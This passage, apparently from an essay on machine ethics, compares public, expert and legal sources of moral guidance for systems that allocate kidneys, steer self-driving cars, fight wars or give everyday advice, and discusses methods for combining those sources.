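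| Kidneys | Law | Discrimination and a general duty of equity | Hard to tell, with few court rulings | Accepting a poor substitute measure | Excluding age for its own sake |
| Driving | Public | Crashes that surveys describe | High on numbers, unstable on age | Following the options on offer | Informing lawmakers |
| Driving | Experts | General principles for crashes | High on personal features, lower on numbers | Leaving principles too general to program | Proposing limits |
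| Driving | Law | Personal characteristics, in Germany | Clear on age, disputed on numbers | Leaving the car without an instruction | Excluding discrimination |
| War | Public | Broad choices of strategy | Divided | Discounting foreign lives | Predicting political pressure |
| War | Experts | The justice of causes and of attacks | High on bombing cities, low on soldiers' equality | Setting standards that armies can't apply | Criticising the law |
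| War | Law | Targets and methods of attack | High on distinction, low on proportionality | Treating aggressor and defender alike | Testing weapons |
| Everyday advice | Public | Almost everything | High in plain cases, uncertain in hard ones | Mistaking custom for morality | Testing plain cases and manners |
| Everyday advice | Experts | Almost everything, in general terms | Divided on theory | Missing what friends expect | Checking reasons |
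| Everyday advice | Law | Fraud, perjury, contracts and some professional duties | Fairly high where it applies | Passing most lies | Catching unlawful advice |

The entries on agreement mix survey results with rougher judgements, because nobody has put the same questions to all three sources in every domain.

### Experts first, then users

A builder can use several sources in sequence. Tolmeijer and colleagues favour starting from the ethics that experts in a domain accept and then checking whether users accept the resulting machine. For kidney allocation, the experts would set the criteria and leave past drinking out of them. The builders would then ask patients, donors and the public what they think of the result.

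If many users object that a heavy drinker got a kidney before someone who never drank, the builders need a rule for how to respond. If the system must be acceptable to users to pass, the public can force the builders to restore a criterion that the experts rejected as unjust. Otherwise, the check only tells the builders how much explaining they have to do. They should decide whether user acceptance is required before they run the check, when they don't yet know whom the result will favour.

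Public acceptance matters unusually much in practice for transplantation, because the public supplies the organs. If people stopped registering as donors because they disliked the rules, fewer patients would get a kidney. So even an ethicist who thinks the public is wrong about drinking would have a reason to take its view into account. But the same reasoning would apply to any prejudice that was widespread enough, so public acceptance can't be the only test.

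The American network has used a version of this sequence with the consultation near the beginning. In early 2022, 431 participants from across the transplant community compared patient profiles to show how much weight each attribute should have (OPTN, 2022). The network's committee used the responses to choose its first set of weights, then worked with researchers at MIT to look for weights that would better meet its own objectives, such as equal access for patients whose immune systems reject most donors. Because the participants came from the transplant community, their answers can't replace a survey of the public. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) argues that legitimate decisions need both information about what the general public considers fair and guidance from ethicists.

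Freedman and colleagues' algorithm gives the public a smaller but more definite role. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the lay scores only to choose between solutions of that size. However mistaken the public's views are, they can't reduce the number of transplants in any round of matching. They can still do harm, since they may make a heavy drinker with blood type O wait much longer. The method also needs a first objective that nearly everyone accepts, such as maximizing transplants in a kidney exchange. A commander who has to weigh soldiers against civilians has no such objective.

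### Law as a minimum

Another way to combine the sources is to discard the options the law forbids and let experts or the public choose among the rest. In Germany, this rules out self-driving cars that use age to decide whom to spare in a crash. It also rules out bombing a city, regardless of what voters think. None of the options for the dinner invitation is illegal, so this method does not narrow the builders' choice.

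For kidney allocation, the method allows both a policy that ignores past drinking and, as far as the Age Discrimination Act is concerned, one that penalises it. A legal minimum can prevent some bad outcomes, but it can't settle a disagreement between the public and experts when both answers are lawful. It also permits any wrong that the law permits, so McMahan's invading soldier can fight throughout an unjust war without falling below it.

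Bunnik proposes a similar arrangement with moral principles instead of statutes. Equal treatment is a "guardrail" that stops a patient's sex, ethnicity, social position or place of residence from counting. Within those limits, policymakers mostly try to get the greatest benefit from each organ. She draws on the medical ethicist Robert Veatch, who ranked principles of justice above good consequences.

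The results then depend largely on which features the guardrail excludes. Bunnik's examples of irrelevant features don't include age, and she defends giving younger patients priority, whereas the German commission listed age as a forbidden feature. The same method therefore lets a hospital favour the young but stops a car from doing so. The difference may be justified, for example because a patient who doesn't get a kidney dies of a disease, while a car that swerves kills someone who might otherwise have been safe. But the method doesn't supply a justification, so the builders would have to.

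### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a collective version of "reflective equilibrium", the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Their method doesn't give any source automatic priority. Researchers collect the public's moral views, set aside those that rest on prejudice or factual mistakes, and compare the rest with several ethical theories. They recommend a policy when both the public and a range of theories support it. Paulo and colleagues consider this a sensible way to take account of both.

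The method gives a clear answer when a car can hit either one person or three. The public strongly prefers to save the three, utilitarians agree, and many people who hold other moral theories would too, at least if the car cannot avoid hitting someone. The method would rule out a preference for people of high social status, because no major moral theory supports it and most of the people who showed it in the Moral Machine's dilemmas rejected it when they adjusted the sliders.

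Age is harder to settle because the public's preference for saving the young shrinks when equal treatment is an option, and the theories conflict. Saving the young usually saves more years of life and fits the fair innings argument, but anyone who thinks every life has an equal claim would object. The method yields no policy when both the public and the theories are divided, so somebody has to decide on other grounds.

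It is most useful for the disagreement about drinking, because it lets researchers test what the disagreement is about. Some people may blame heavy drinkers because they think anyone could stop. Researchers could explain to half of the respondents what is known about addiction, then ask everyone about the same patients. If the explanation removed most of the difference in priority between drinkers and non-drinkers, the preference rested largely on a factual mistake, and researchers would have good reason to set it aside. If people still wanted to put drinkers last, Bunnik and the public would disagree about responsibility itself, and more medical information wouldn't resolve that.

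The researchers need to be careful about what they call prejudice, because a team can always find a bias to explain a popular view it dislikes, and tends not to look for one when it likes the view. They should therefore publish which views they set aside and why, as builders should for the legal readings they reject.

They also have to decide when to apply the law. If a German car maker applies it first, nobody discusses age, because the law doesn't allow the car to take age into account. If the car maker applies it last, people might discuss age and conclude that cars should favour children. The company could then ask parliament to change the law, but until the law changed, it would have to sell the car that ignores age.
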